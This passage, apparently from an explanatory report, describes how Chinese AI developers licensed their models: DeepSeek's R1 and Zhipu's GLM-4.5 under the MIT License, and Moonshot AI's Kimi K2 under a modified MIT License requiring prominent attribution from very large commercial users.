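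Other Chinese developers went further by adopting the MIT License, a short text that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology first used for software. It lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice and license text. It sets no user limits and excludes no types of business. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 under it in January 2025 and expressly allowed people to train other models on R1's output. In 2023, Zhipu had asked companies to register before using its ChatGLM2-6B commercially, but it released GLM-4.5 under the MIT License in July 2025.

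Some developers kept a condition for the largest users. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified MIT License. The one added clause applies to commercial products that have more than 100 million monthly active users or earn more than 20 million dollars a month. Their makers must display the name "Kimi K2" prominently in the product, but they do not need permission.
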